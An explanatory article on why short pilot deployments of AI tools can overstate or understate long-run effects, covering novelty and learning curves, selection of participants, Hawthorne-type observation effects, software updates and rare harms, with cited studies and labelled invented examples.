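# How much short deployment pilots tell us about long-run AI effects

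## What does a pilot measure, and what does it leave out?

Organisations considering an AI tool usually try it on a small scale first. A hospital might give a few dozen doctors software that drafts their notes, or a retailer might give some of its service agents an assistant that suggests replies to customers. A *pilot* is a time-limited deployment of this kind, usually lasting from days to about six months, that an organisation runs to help decide whether to use the tool more widely. That decision often stands for years, so relying on a pilot means assuming that the tool's effect will be similar once everybody has it and using it is routine. This assumption can fail for several reasons, some of which make the pilot's results better than the long-run effect and others worse.

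### The basic terms

*Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a four-week pilot of an AI assistant for after-sales service agents at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, which began in January 2024. The pilot included 5,940 agents, all with less than a year in the job. Chance decided which 2,895 agents got the assistant and which 3,045 worked without it. This is called *randomisation*. Without it, keen or quick agents might have volunteered to use the assistant, and their good results would have been wrongly credited to it. The agents without the assistant are the *control group*, and their results are used to estimate how the other agents would have done without it.

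Some pilots have neither feature. In 2024, six US health systems recruited volunteer clinicians to use an AI scribe, software that drafts the clinical note from the conversation with the patient. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* reports on surveys the clinicians filled in before they started and again 30 days later. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the scribe's effect from the effects of anything else that changed during the month, such as the clinic becoming quieter.

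Both pilots are meant to measure a *treatment effect*, the difference between an outcome with the AI tool and the same outcome without it. If agents handle 57 chats a day with an assistant and would have handled 50 without it, the effect is seven chats a day, or 14%. A treatment effect can also be zero or negative.

*Exposure time* is how long a given person has used the tool. A nurse who joins a ward in June, five months after the ward adopted a warning system, has an exposure time of zero, while her colleagues have five months. The *long-run effect* is the treatment effect after use has become routine, in the whole population that will use the tool. For Alibaba, that might mean the effect on all its agents, including veterans, a year or two after launch. The experiment cannot measure this effect because the company gave the assistant to every agent on 20 February 2024, the day after the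 pilot ended, which left no control group.

### Four ways the later situation differs

A tool's effect depends on how long people have used it (d), who they are (p), whether anyone is watching them (o) and which version of the software they have (s). We can write this treatment effect as τ(d, p, o, s).

A pilot estimates τ(d₀, p₀, o₀, s₀), the effect after a short exposure (d₀) on the people who took part (p₀), while somebody observed them (o₀), with one version of the system (s₀). The decision depends on the long-run effect, τ(d₁, p₁, o₁, s₁). Changing one argument at a time splits the difference between the two effects into four terms.

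| Term | Difference | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Time | τ(d₁, p₀, o₀, s₀) − τ(d₀, p₀, o₀, s₀) | Weeks of use become years |
| Population | τ(d₁, p₁, o₀, s₀) − τ(d₁, p₀, o₀, s₀) | Participants give way to all users |
| Observation | τ(d₁, p₁, o₁, s₀) − τ(d₁, p₁, o₀, s₀) | The study ends and use goes on |
| System | τ(d₁, p₁, o₁, s₁) − τ(d₁, p₁, o₁, s₀) | Updates replace the pilot's version |

The intermediate values cancel, so the four terms add up exactly to the long-run effect minus the pilot's effect. For an outcome where more is better, a negative term means the pilot was too favourable in that respect.

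The time term combines several changes in how people use a tool. *Facilitating Longitudinal Interaction Studies of AI Systems* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists some that may occur with continued use: early excitement settles, users learn how the tool behaves, they use it for tasks its designers never planned, or they stop using it. These changes can raise or lower the effect, and online platforms, which run thousands of randomised tests a year, have seen both. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 26 experts from industry and universities, cites a badge feature at Pinterest whose effect on daily users shrank from 7% to 2.5%. It also cites a test of advertising load at the music service Pandora, where effects after a year could be more than double those at two months. The experts thought reversals of sign were rare.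 However, these examples involve changes to websites and apps, which are quite different from a doctor's use of a diagnostic aid, and systematic public evidence on how effects change over time is scarce, according to the paper.

A two-week deployment in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) had three of the four problems. It was too short to catch slow decisions such as a change of career, its sample leaned towards frequent users of language models, and participants may have been more critical because they knew they were in a study. The fourth problem, changes to the system, is difficult for platforms too. Sigerson and colleagues list treatments that keep evolving during a long experiment as an unsolved problem.

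Studies of AI coding assistants give a rough idea of how large the combined gap can be. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled these studies and found a gain of 0.73 standard deviations in laboratory experiments. In companies the gain was 0.19, too small to distinguish from zero. This suggests that short, controlled studies give results that are too favourable, but the evidence is moderate at best. Only three of the studies took place in companies, and they differed from the laboratory studies in task, people and setting all at once, so nobody can tell which of the four terms produced the difference.

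### An invented example

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a call centre runs a six-week pilot with volunteers and finds that an assistant raises the number of chats per agent by 14%. Over the next year, the novelty effect, which is the temporary change in behaviour caused by a new tool, wears off, and the gain falls by 4 percentage points. It rises by 5 points as agents learn when the assistant is worth asking. It falls by 3 points when the tool is extended from volunteers to everybody, and by another 2 when agents are no longer being observed. The long-run effect of the same software is therefore 14 − 4 + 5 − 3 − 2 = 10%.

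The pilot's nine points of upward bias and five points of downward bias partly cancel, so its estimate of 14% is four points above the true effect of 10%. If learning had added nine points instead of five, the pilot would have been exactly right, by luck. A manager who knows about novelty, observation and selection (the systematic difference between the volunteers and the eventual users) and subtracts all three gets 5%, which is five points too low and so less accurate than the uncorrected figure. If the assistant breaks even at 8%, she will reject a tool she should have bought. Correcting a pilot only for the biases that inflate it is no safer than taking it at face value.

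The size of each term also depends on the order of subtraction, because the causes interact. In the table, time comes first. The effect among volunteers rises from 14% to 15%, a time term of +1, and switching to all staff then lowers it to 12%, a population term of −3. Suppose the staff who did not volunteer are slower starters, so that the effect across all staff would have been only 9% at six weeks. If population comes first, its term is then −5. The effect rises to 12% over the year because slow starters have more to learn, so the time term is +3. The total change is −2 points in either order.

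The statement "selection accounts for three points" is incomplete unless it gives the exposure time. The four factors (time, people, observation and system) can be changed one at a time in 24 different orders, none more correct than the others. Even with just two settings for each factor, there are 16 combinations, and a pilot covers only one of them.

### What methodologists now list

Recent formal guidance addresses these worries. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, sets out five principles and 33 guidelines for experiments that randomly assign people to work with or without AI. Much of it adapts older standards from psychology, medicine and economics. An appendix lists the threats to such a trial and includes all four terms.

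The time category covers insufficient follow-up and short study duration. The paper's example is a one-hour coding experiment, which cannot show whether workers build lasting skills or come to depend on the tool. The population category covers convenience sampling and tools that help novices but do nothing for experts. The system category covers models that the supplier updates without notice during the trial and results that don't carry over to the next version.

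The paper handles the effects of observation less well. Its catalogue puts novelty and Hawthorne effects in a single entry, although they need different remedies. Novelty fades with exposure time, so a longer pilot helps. A Hawthorne effect, a change in behaviour caused by knowing that one is being studied, may last as long as the researchers stay. The paper's template sentence for reporting results also has slots for the population, the form of AI access and the study period, but not for how closely participants were observed.

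Some of the other threats bias the pilot's own estimate of τ(d₀, p₀, o₀, s₀). The tool looks less useful than it is when control-group members quietly use a chatbot of their own, or work harder to prove they can manage without it. It looks more useful when they lose motivation because they missed out. Randomisation at the start does not prevent any of these problems. Even when a trial avoids them, the guidelines state explicitly that showing AI caused a difference does not show that the difference will persist beyond the study period.

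According to the paper, nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research. Its catalogue of threats is good evidence of what specialists worry about, but it gives no general estimate of the size of each threat or the direction of their combined effect.

### How long studies last

Several counts cover some AI field studies, but none covers them all. Most of the study lengths they include are in weeks.

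*SPHERE*, by Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2025), reviewed 39 papers on systems built on language models. Only two of them studied how people used the system in a real deployment. One deployment lasted three days and the other more than six months. *Scoping the Landscape of Large Language Model-based Affective Personal Informatics* (2026), a review of AI tools that help people track their emotions, found that 28 studies (62.2%) ran for a week or longer, which it counts as longitudinal. The examples it gives ran for four and eight weeks. In the meta-analysis by Maier and colleagues, seven of the ten studies of how AI affects learning to program had interventions shorter than ten weeks.

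Evaluations in medicine seem similarly short. *Beyond Time Saved* (Ekstrom, 2026) tabulates six published evaluations of AI scribes in routine care. Three followed clinicians for one month, five weeks and ten weeks; another ran for "several months", one had a follow-up that varied by clinician, and one lasted about a year. Ekstrom chose the six as illustrations, so they are not a complete list. The controlled trials of chatbots described in *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) ran for three to twelve weeks. Experiments on online platforms typically last between three days and three months, according to Sigerson and colleagues, who also cite a survey of 13 organisations in which most tests ran for two weeks or less.

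A study's length alone doesn't show whether it overestimates or underestimates the long-run effect, because a two-week trial may catch the novelty effect at its peak or users at their clumsiest. These counts are fairly firm evidence that d₀ is usually a matter of weeks, so for most AI tools people are guessing at the time term.

### Late effects and rare ones

A pilot can miss a harm in two ways. In the first, the harm is absent or slight during the pilot and grows with use afterward. Mitchell and colleagues call such effects longitudinal, defining them as effects that become more pronounced, or only appear, with longer use. The 2026 guidelines add that some harms, including loss of skill, may appear only after sustained use or when somebody takes the tool away.

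In the second case, τ has not changed. The harm was there from the first day, but the pilot was too small to detect it reliably. If a tool injures one patient in 2,000, a pilot with 1,000 patients has about a 61% chance of recording no injuries. If it records one, the estimated rate will be one in 1,000, twice the true figure. Chance can therefore make the estimate too low or too high, but most often the pilot will record no injuries. Small samples are normal in the research literature, too. Ma and colleagues found that only five of the 39 papers they reviewed had more than 30 participants.

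Running a pilot for more months helps detect slow effects, while including more people helps detect rare ones. A study can do one well without doing the other at all. Alibaba's agents handled about 2.56 million chats during the 28-day pilot. That was enough to reveal quite uncommon faults, provided someone was recording them, but the pilot was too short to show how a year with the assistant affects an agent's own judgement.

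When a harm comes to light a year into full use, the pilot may have missed it because it had too few participants or because it was too short. Sorting the cases by exposure time helps to show which. If people in their first month with the tool cause or suffer the harm as often as people in their twelfth, the harm was probably present from the start and the pilot needed more participants. If the rate climbs with exposure, even a much larger pilot of the same length would have missed it.

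## Does the benefit fade once the tool is no longer new?

People tend to use a new tool more in the first few weeks than they will later. They try every feature, show it to colleagues and forgive its mistakes. This novelty effect influences the results of a short pilot far more than those of years of routine use, so the pilot overstates the long-run level of outcomes that curiosity increases, such as how often staff use the tool or how highly they rate it.

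Two other early effects make the result too low. With *initial resistance*, people who were quick at the old way of working are slower until they get used to the new one. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a website whose new navigation hampers its most experienced visitors for a while. With *learning*, users gradually find out what the tool does well, how to word a request and when it isn't worth asking. Resistance ends once people regain their old speed, but learning can keep raising the benefit for months.

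Online experimenters use "primacy" for two effects. Kohavi and colleagues use it for experienced visitors' slow start, while Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, use it for engagement that grows as people adopt a feature. Both teams worked at Microsoft.

High early use can reflect confusion rather than enthusiasm. Sadeghi and colleagues describe a test on Microsoft's news homepage in which a button that used to open the Outlook.com website opened the Mail app instead. Clicks rose by 28% on that button and 27% on the one next to it, but the gain on the main button shrank quickly from day to day. The team believes that confused users clicked again when the wrong thing opened, and may have tried the neighbouring button to see if it had changed too. Microsoft stopped the test early. A hospital that judges an AI assistant by how often staff open it could likewise mistake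 confusion for interest.

A change can also produce both a novelty effect and a lasting benefit. When Microsoft made the Hotmail link on its MSN homepage open in a separate tab, Kohavi and colleagues saw a strong novelty effect, but some of the gain lasted and the company kept the change.

### A model of fading and learning

The simplest model of fading is an exponential decay:

τ(d) = L + a·exp(−d/λ)

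Here τ(d) is the treatment effect after exposure time d, with the people, the observation and the software held fixed. L is the long-run level, a is the extra benefit at the start, and λ sets how slowly the extra fades. After a time λ, 37% of it is left. A pilot of length D usually reports the average effect over the whole period, which is

L + a·(λ/D)·(1 − exp(−D/λ))

Suppose an assistant has a long-run gain of 4%, plus a novelty effect that starts at 8 percentage points and decays exponentially with a time constant λ of three weeks. The total gain is 12% at the start and 6.1% at the end of week four. A four-week pilot averages 4 + 8 × 0.75 × 0.736, or about 8.4%, which is more than double the long-run gain. A 12-week pilot still averages 6.0%, because the inflated early weeks are included. The last four of those 12 weeks average 4.3%, so a longer pilot helps mostly because the early weeks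 can be discarded.

Learning adds a term with the opposite sign:

τ(d) = L + a·exp(−d/λ) − b·exp(−d/μ)

The new term is the benefit users miss because they are still clumsy with the tool. It starts at b and shrinks over a time μ. If b is 8 percentage points, μ is 10 weeks and the earlier numbers stay the same, the long-run gain is still 4%, but a four-week pilot averages only 1.8%. If the tool needs a 3% gain to pay for itself, the company will wrongly turn it down.

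| Length of pilot | Novelty only: whole pilot | Novelty only: last four weeks | Novelty and learning: whole pilot | Novelty and learning: last four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 8.4% | 8.4% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 12 weeks | 6.0% | 4.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 26 weeks | 4.9% | 4.0% | 2.1% | 3.3% |

The trend within the pilot is misleading too. The novelty effect and users' clumsiness with the tool cancel out at the start, so the gain begins at 4%. Novelty then fades faster than skill grows, and the gain falls to 0.7% by the end of week four. It reaches its lowest point in week six and recovers to 3.4% after six months. Anyone who saw only the first month would conclude that the pilot's average was too high, when it is less than half the long-run gain. A falling trend during a pilot doesn't prove that the pilot overstates the benefit.

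### Estimating the change from data

Sadeghi and colleagues estimate how the effect changes without running a special experiment. They divide an ordinary randomised test into equal periods, usually of a week or more. Let T₁ be the average outcome in the first period for the group with the feature, and Tₜ the average for the same group in period t. C₁ and Cₜ are the corresponding averages for the control group. The change in the effect is

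δₜ = (Tₜ − T₁) − (Cₜ − C₁)

Suppose call-centre agents with an assistant go from 56 chats a day in week one to 53 in week four, while agents without it go from 50 to 49. The difference between the two changes is (−3) − (−1) = −2, so the assistant's effect has fallen from six chats to four. Economists call this method *difference-in-differences*. Subtracting the control group's change removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as fewer customers calling. If this difference is larger than chance would explain, the benefit is fading when it is negative and growing when it is positive.

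The method compares each group with itself, so lasting differences between people mostly cancel out and the estimate is more precise. The team checked this by simulating a 14-day experiment in which an artificial effect decayed at a rate of 0.333 a day. Over 1,000 runs, the method gave an average rate of 0.339, with a standard error of 0.052. Google's method, which gives the feature to new groups of users on staggered dates, gave 0.581, with a standard error of 2.107, because it had to split the same users into 14 groups instead of two.

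To predict the long-run effect, the researchers fit a decay curve to the series of δₜ and add the level it approaches to the effect in the first period. This works if the effect follows a single decay curve. In the invented example with learning, a single curve fitted to the values at the start and at the end of each of the four weeks levels off at about 0.3%, although the true long-run gain is 4%. The curve fits those points closely, so the analyst would have no warning that the prediction is wrong. The estimator is good for detecting whether an effect changed during a pilot, but much weaker for predicting the long-run effect.

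The method also doesn't show why an effect changed. In another of the paper's examples, with about 300,000 users in each group, a Microsoft application showed users a special page instead of the regular one after an update. Views of the regular page were 5.1% lower in the first three days but only 1.2% lower in the third week, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The paper attributes the change to users learning. However, the special page appeared only at the first launch, so part of the early drop may be one missing page view per user, which matters less the more often people open the application.

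Seasons cause a similar problem. Comparing against a control group removes seasonal changes in the workload, but not seasonal changes in how much the tool helps. If a triage tool is most useful when a hospital is crowded, a pilot that starts in flu season will show a smaller benefit by spring, however experienced the staff become. Sadeghi and colleagues think large biases of this kind are rare in online experiments, but there is less reason to be confident of that for a single pilot at one hospital.

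### Charts that show a decline when there is none

Many teams follow a pilot on a cumulative chart, where each point is the average effect from the first day up to that day. These charts tend to show trends even when the true effect is constant. Suppose the true effect is 4% every day, but the first day's result is 10% by chance and every later day's is exactly 4%. The cumulative figures are then 10%, 7%, 6%, 5.5% and 5.2%. This decline looks like novelty wearing off, but it comes entirely from the first day's chance result.

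Chance results of this kind are common because the first point on the chart is based on the least data. For a three-week experiment on a feature with no effect, Kohavi and colleagues calculate that the first day's result has a 67% chance of falling outside the final 95% confidence interval. They illustrate this with a test in which both groups had the same product. The measured difference between the groups started below zero and rose for four days. A straight line through those points would have put it above zero by day six, but it settled at zero.

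The team believes that most suspected cases of novelty and primacy are artefacts like this. It found no experiment in which either one turned a statistically significant effect into a significant effect in the opposite direction. Plotting each week separately avoids the artefact, though the points are noisier.

Cumulative charts can also show a declining effect for a tool that works equally well throughout, if people use it only on some days. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (Chen, Liu and Xu, 2018) gives the example of a LinkedIn prompt that doubles the number of invitations people send on the day they see it and does nothing on other days. The analysis counts every day of the experiment for anyone who has seen the prompt at least once. If each person has a one-in-five chance of seeing it on any day, and is otherwise equally active every day, the paper's formula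 gives an effect of 100% after one day, 56% after two and 25% after a week, eventually approaching 20%. The average falls because it includes a growing share of days without the prompt. A chart for a diagnostic aid that doctors need only once a week would decline for the same reason.

Some effects really do change over time. Microsoft's *External Validity of Online Experiments* (2024) compares seven-day and 14-day results for a month of the company's tests. Among the statistically significant results, the 14-day estimate fell outside the seven-day 95% confidence interval 9% of the time. If effects were stable and the estimates were simple averages, this would happen only about 0.6% of the time, because the 14-day result includes the first week's data. Many of these cases showed steady trends of the kind that novelty and learning produce. In others, the effect rose and fell from day to day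 with no trend.

This is strong evidence that the effect of a software change in one week is usually a fair guide to its effect the next week. It is much weaker evidence about its effect a year later, or about tools that change how people do their jobs.

### What happens with AI tools

Researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use technology, have mostly treated novelty as a decline in interest over time. Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026), in *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, measured the effect of the word "new" at first use. Their 48 participants tried two versions each of a mouse, a keyboard, a search engine and an AI chatbot. The two versions worked identically and differed only in appearance and in whether they were labelled "old" or "new".

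Up to 77% of participants preferred the version labelled "new". Participants rated the search engine up to 7.1% higher when it had that label. Chatbot ratings depended on which version a person preferred, with the favourite scoring up to 11.6% higher. Performance changed less, although people missed 9.7% fewer targets with the "new" mouse and had error rates up to 7.2% lower on the "new" keyboard. The label also affected participants who were readier to embrace new technology.

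Since the products were identical and the researchers balanced the order and the labels, this is good evidence that newness alone inflates opinions. In the decay model, it gives a rough idea of *a* for ratings but no information about λ, because the study did not follow people over time. It also suggests that satisfaction surveys overstate the benefit more than measurements of output do.

Most studies of AI workflows consist of a single session of 30 to 60 minutes, according to *Not Just Novelty* (Long, Gero and Chilton, 2024), which tracked 12 computer-science researchers for three weeks. Each participant used a seven-step tool based on GPT-4 in ten sessions of about 20 minutes to write the opening tweet of a thread explaining a technical topic. They filled in a survey after each session and later told an interviewer when they first felt they fully understood the tool. On average, this took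 4.3 sessions, or about 1.4 hours of use.

The average usefulness rating rose from 5.47 out of 7 before that point to 6.32 after it. Participants' ratings of their own performance rose from 5.15 to 6.19, and the share of tweets they judged accurate and unbiased rose from 68% to 86%. Much of the improvement seems to have come from customisation. Ratings of the seven individual steps hardly changed, but the rating for editing the tool's prompts (the instructions it sends to the language model) rose from 5.07 to 5.87. Users had learned to reword the prompts to keep the model on topic, or to ask for 20 suggestions instead of five.

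Long and colleagues conclude that there was no novelty effect, but the improvement is probably smaller than the difference between these averages. One participant, whose topics were a poor fit for the tool, never felt familiar with it, so all ten of that person's sessions counted toward the "before" average. Comparing sessions by date avoids this problem. Average usefulness was 5.82 after the first session, 6.03 in the second week and 6.06 in the third. It rose by about a quarter of a point, nearly all of it by week two.

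The study also had no control group, and the tool changed in the third week, when it began giving the model users' earlier tweets as examples. The study is reasonable evidence that the tool's appeal lasted three weeks, but weak evidence that its appeal grew.

Ratings can rise while other effects of using the tool get worse. Four of the 12 participants said they had become less involved and felt less ownership of the tweets. One described relying more on the tool and becoming more of a reviewer of its work.

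Three weeks is long by the standards of this research, and longer studies are hard to run. The 2025 workshop proposal by Long and colleagues mentions the difficulty of recruiting and keeping participants, fixing bugs during the study, and studying use without constant observation. Evidence from older technologies is mixed. *Not Just Novelty* cites research where game-like learning systems stayed useful after the novelty wore off, and other research where activity trackers and smart speakers did not.

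### When to expect fading and when to expect growth

A benefit is most likely to fade when it depends on getting people's attention. Chen and colleagues built a detector that looks for steady trends in a feature's daily effects, and applied it to LinkedIn's experiments. The changes most prone to novelty effects were notifications and badges, recommendation systems with few items to recommend, and large redesigns, which users explore at first. The shrinking effect of Pinterest's badge feature fits this pattern, and an AI alert that nurses learn to dismiss probably would too.

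The recommendation systems may run out of useful suggestions before people lose interest. A person has only so many former colleagues for LinkedIn to suggest. An AI tool that searches medication records for old mistakes would have the same limit, because it would find most of the backlog in the first few months. Its benefit would then fall to that of catching new mistakes, even if staff were still as keen to use it.

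The benefit is more likely to grow when a tool takes skill to use well or when users can adapt it to their own work, as with the editable prompts. Growth is also likely when experienced staff have to give up a fast routine, because the early results include the slowdown from switching. Kohavi and colleagues suggest analysing new users separately, because they have no old habits to unlearn. This works less well for an AI assistant at work, which may be as novel to new recruits as to everyone else.

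A bad start can depress results for months. Kohavi and colleagues describe a bug that gave some users of Microsoft's search engine, Bing, a very poor experience. Three months later, those users had still not fully returned to their earlier level of use. If a pilot begins with a faulty version of an AI tool, participants may keep avoiding the tool long after the supplier has fixed it, and the pilot will understate what later users would gain.

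A tool's benefit can shrink on one outcome and grow on another. Doctors might rate an AI scribe lower after three months than in the first week, yet finish their notes faster because they have learned which parts of the draft need correcting. Applying the same novelty correction to every result would then make the satisfaction estimate more accurate and the time-saved estimate less accurate. There is fairly strong evidence that novelty inflates ratings, but too little evidence about the amount and quality of work people do with AI to justify a standard correction in either direction.

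## Do people work differently because they are being studied?

During a pilot, researchers interview the staff, managers follow the weekly figures, and the supplier hopes for a sale. People may work differently because of this attention (the Hawthorne effect), and the difference may disappear when the pilot ends, so the first table includes an observation term. This term can be positive or negative, and there is little evidence about its size in AI deployments.

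### The lighting experiments

In 1924, engineers began testing whether brighter light made workers more productive at Western Electric's Hawthorne plant, a telephone equipment factory near Chicago. They varied the artificial light in three departments where women assembled switches and wound coils. In the last phase, they blacked out the windows of one room and lowered the light in steps from 11.5 foot-candles to 1.4, which they kept for one day. The lighting tests ended in 1927. A second series of experiments, on five women in a separate test room, ran until 1932.

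The name "Hawthorne effect" came later, in a 1953 methods textbook by John French, who wrote that output in the test room had risen only because of the women's special position and treatment. Jones (1992), in *Was There a Hawthorne Effect?*, points out that French cited no statistical analysis that could support the claim. Later textbooks told a more dramatic story, in which output rose after every change, even when the researchers brought back the poor lighting. Jones analysed 270 weeks of data from the test room and found little or no sign that experimental changes as such raised output.

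Most scholars thought the data from the Hawthorne lighting tests were lost until two economists found them in archives in Milwaukee and Boston. *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?* (Levitt and List, 2011) calls the familiar accounts of the data "entirely fictional". In the first year, output in all three rooms rose to about 10% above its starting level and fell when the tests stopped for the summer, which looks like a Hawthorne effect. But output also rose in all three rooms in the second year and fell again in summer, even though only one room took part in the tests that year.

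The timing of the changes also explains why output seemed to jump after each one. The engineers always altered the lights on a Sunday, when the factory was closed. Output rose sharply the next day, but Levitt and List found the same rise on Mondays when the lighting had not changed, because output was always low on Saturdays.

Some hints of an effect remain. Output was 3–4% higher while experiments were running, but the difference disappeared when the economists compared only periods in the same room and month. The women also responded more to artificial light, which the experimenters controlled, than to daylight, but a typical change in artificial light raised output by less than 1%. The original experiments are therefore weak evidence for the Hawthorne effect.

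### What later studies found

McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne (2014), in *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect*, reviewed 19 studies designed to measure how taking part in research changes behaviour. In some, people filled in a questionnaire, while in others they worked in front of an observer or just knew a study was going on. Twelve of the 19 found at least one statistically significant effect.

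The fourteen studies with yes-or-no outcomes gave a combined odds ratio of 1.17 (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 1.30). If half of all people would do something anyway, an odds ratio of 1.17 means that about 54% would do it in a study. The five randomised trials in this group gave a smaller odds ratio of 1.06, with a confidence interval that included 1, which means no effect.

The effect varies widely around these averages. Ten paediatricians prescribed unnecessary antibiotics in 46% of viral cases when nobody was recording them and in 17% when researchers were recording. Academic reviewers who knew they were in a study wrote reviews of the same quality as those who did not know, and being studied did not make obstetricians' estimates of babies' weights more accurate. Differences between the studies, rather than chance, account for about 93% of the variation in the results.

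McCambridge and colleagues conclude that there is no single Hawthorne effect. For example, a questionnaire may make people think about something for the first time, while an observer may make them follow a rule they already know. A companion article, *Research participation effects* (McCambridge, Kypri and Elbourne, 2014), proposes the broader term in its title. The review is good evidence that studying people can change what they do, but it doesn't provide a number to subtract from the results of an AI pilot.

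### Hand hygiene with and without an observer

Hand hygiene gives clearer evidence because machines can count what people do when no observer is there. Rahe, Exner and Kruse (2026), in *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations*, studied a German intensive care unit whose disinfectant dispensers logged every use. On ten mornings, a student openly watched staff in two rooms and found that they disinfected their hands 70% of the times the rules required it.

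The dispensers recorded 3.9 uses per patient per hour during these sessions, but only 2.6 in the same rooms at the same time on other days. Use fell back to its usual level as soon as the student left. Rahe and colleagues estimate that the true rate was 53%, after reducing the 70% by 24%. But the drop from 3.9 to 2.6 in their own counts is 33%, which would put the true rate at about 47%. Both estimates are valid only if staff had equally many reasons to clean their hands on both kinds of day, which can't be determined from the dispenser counts.

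Who is watching also matters. In the same unit, a well-known hygiene specialist had recorded rates of 80–85% over the years. The amount of disinfectant per use, however, hardly changed under observation.

Staff in other hospitals also clean their hands more often when they are watched. In a Brazilian intensive care unit described in *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance*, staff cleaned their hands on 40.3% of occasions with no human observer present, 25 to 30 percentage points less often than with one. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* summarises earlier comparisons of open and secret observation, which found gaps of 7 to 34 points. This is strong evidence that observation inflates hand hygiene rates. Checking an AI's output resembles hand hygiene in that people know how to do it and may skip it when busy,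 but this is only an analogy.

### Being watched while using AI

The closest experiment on AI suggests the opposite. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelancers for a half-hour job categorising images. The workers gave an answer, saw an AI's recommendation and could then revise their answer. An evaluator's ratings helped decide who would get a second job at double the pay. Some workers knew the evaluator would see only their accuracy, while others knew the evaluator would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

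Workers whose reliance on the AI was visible switched in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% for the rest, and were less accurate (76.4% compared with 79.1%). They seem to have feared looking unsure of their own judgement. This fear had some basis, because when Almog later had workers rate one another, they penalised three adopted recommendations slightly more than one wrong answer.

If managers can see who relies on the AI during a pilot, people may use it less than they will later. The pilot would then understate both the benefit of good advice and the harm of bad advice, because people would follow the advice more often once they felt free to.

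Replacing human reviewers with software may also change behaviour. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026) found that people who expected an AI to assess their work produced more than people who expected a human, but the quality was lower for a given quantity. If a company has experts assess the work during a pilot and software assess it afterwards, output could rise and quality fall even though the AI tool it piloted hasn't changed.

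### Guessing what the researcher wants

People may also try to give researchers the answer they seem to want. Psychologists call the cues that invite this *demand characteristics*. At Hawthorne, an electrician once pretended to change the lighting by swapping bulbs for others of the same power, and the women still told the researchers which light they preferred. Dell and colleagues (cited in Ma and colleagues) found that people given two identical options favoured the one they thought the researcher had made.

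Knowing they are being studied will usually make people too favourable in interviews and satisfaction surveys, especially if the supplier's own staff ask the questions. It can also make them too critical, if they think the researchers are looking for faults or if they fear they will lose their jobs because of a good result.

### Expecting the AI to help

A sugar pill can make patients feel better because they expect it to work. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) tested whether AI can have a similar effect. In their second experiment, participants solved two sets of 40 word puzzles. For one set, they believed that an AI was reading their stress levels through the webcam and choosing puzzles to suit them. There was no AI, and the difficulty stayed the same.

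The 75 people in the analysis expected to solve about 24 puzzles with the AI, which was imaginary, and 21 without it. They solved 61.2% with it and 60.8% without it, a difference easily explained by chance. Afterwards, they still rated their performance as better with the AI.

Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance*, found that people identified letters on a screen slightly faster and more accurately when they thought an AI was adapting the task (604 milliseconds, 90.1% accuracy) than when they thought it was off (611 milliseconds, 89.4%). This happened even among participants who had read that the AI made performance worse. Practice had a larger effect, since participants were 23 milliseconds faster in the second half of the experiment than in the first.

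In the newest of these experiments, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) had 28 students use an ordinary computer mouse that they sometimes believed was AI-assisted (*AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*). The students expected to do better with the "AI" mouse, but their speed, accuracy, workload and usability ratings did not differ significantly. With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Kloft and colleagues found.

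There is fairly strong evidence that calling a tool "AI" raises people's expectations of it. The evidence that the label affects their ratings after use is mixed, and the evidence that it affects their performance is weak. None of the three experiments lasted much more than an hour. Users will still know that the tool is AI once it is routine, so their expectations bias a pilot only if those expectations later change. A pilot may overstate the long-run effect if it opens with an enthusiastic speech from the chief executive, and understate it if the first users are suspicious but later ones hear good things from colleagues.

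### Support that ends with the pilot

Pilots often come with training, a quick helpline and engineers who fix problems overnight. Similarly, according to Jones, the five women in the Hawthorne test room got rest breaks, a pay scheme based on their own group's output, fewer types of switch to assemble and more freedom to talk. People who credited the women's output to attention alone ignored these changes.

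*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists extra workflow support bundled with the AI as a threat to validity. The result is usually too favourable because it combines the effects of the tool and the support. If one engineer supports 40 users in a pilot, a company would need 100 engineers to give 4,000 users the same help. If the company instead uses what it learned in the pilot to write better training, the pilot result could be too pessimistic.

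The effect of losing support may also take time to appear. People trained during the pilot keep much of what they learned, so results may stay steady at first and decline as new staff replace them. None of the AI experiments described here measured this effect, so there is no good estimate of its size.

### What randomisation removes

Even after randomisation, the study can affect the two groups differently. Let h₁ be the change that the study causes in the group with the tool, and h₀ the change it causes in the control group. If τ is the tool's effect without any study, the pilot measures

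τ + h₁ − h₀

If being observed makes everyone take shorter breaks and handle two more chats a day, h₁ and h₀ are both 2 and cancel out when the groups are compared. They do not cancel if observation changes how people use the AI, such as how carefully they check its output, because the control group has no AI output to check.

Suppose an AI drafts letters for a clinic and makes errors in 10 out of every 100 (the numbers here are invented). Under observation, staff catch eight of the faulty letters, so two go out. Staff who write their own letters send out four faulty ones per 100, whether or not anyone is watching. In the pilot, the AI therefore halves the number of faulty letters. Once the observers leave, staff catch only five of the AI's faulty letters, so five go out, one more than without the AI. The pilot's result has the wrong sign for unobserved use, even though randomisation worked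 perfectly. Staff catch fewer errors as soon as observation ends, whereas vigilance decline builds up over time.

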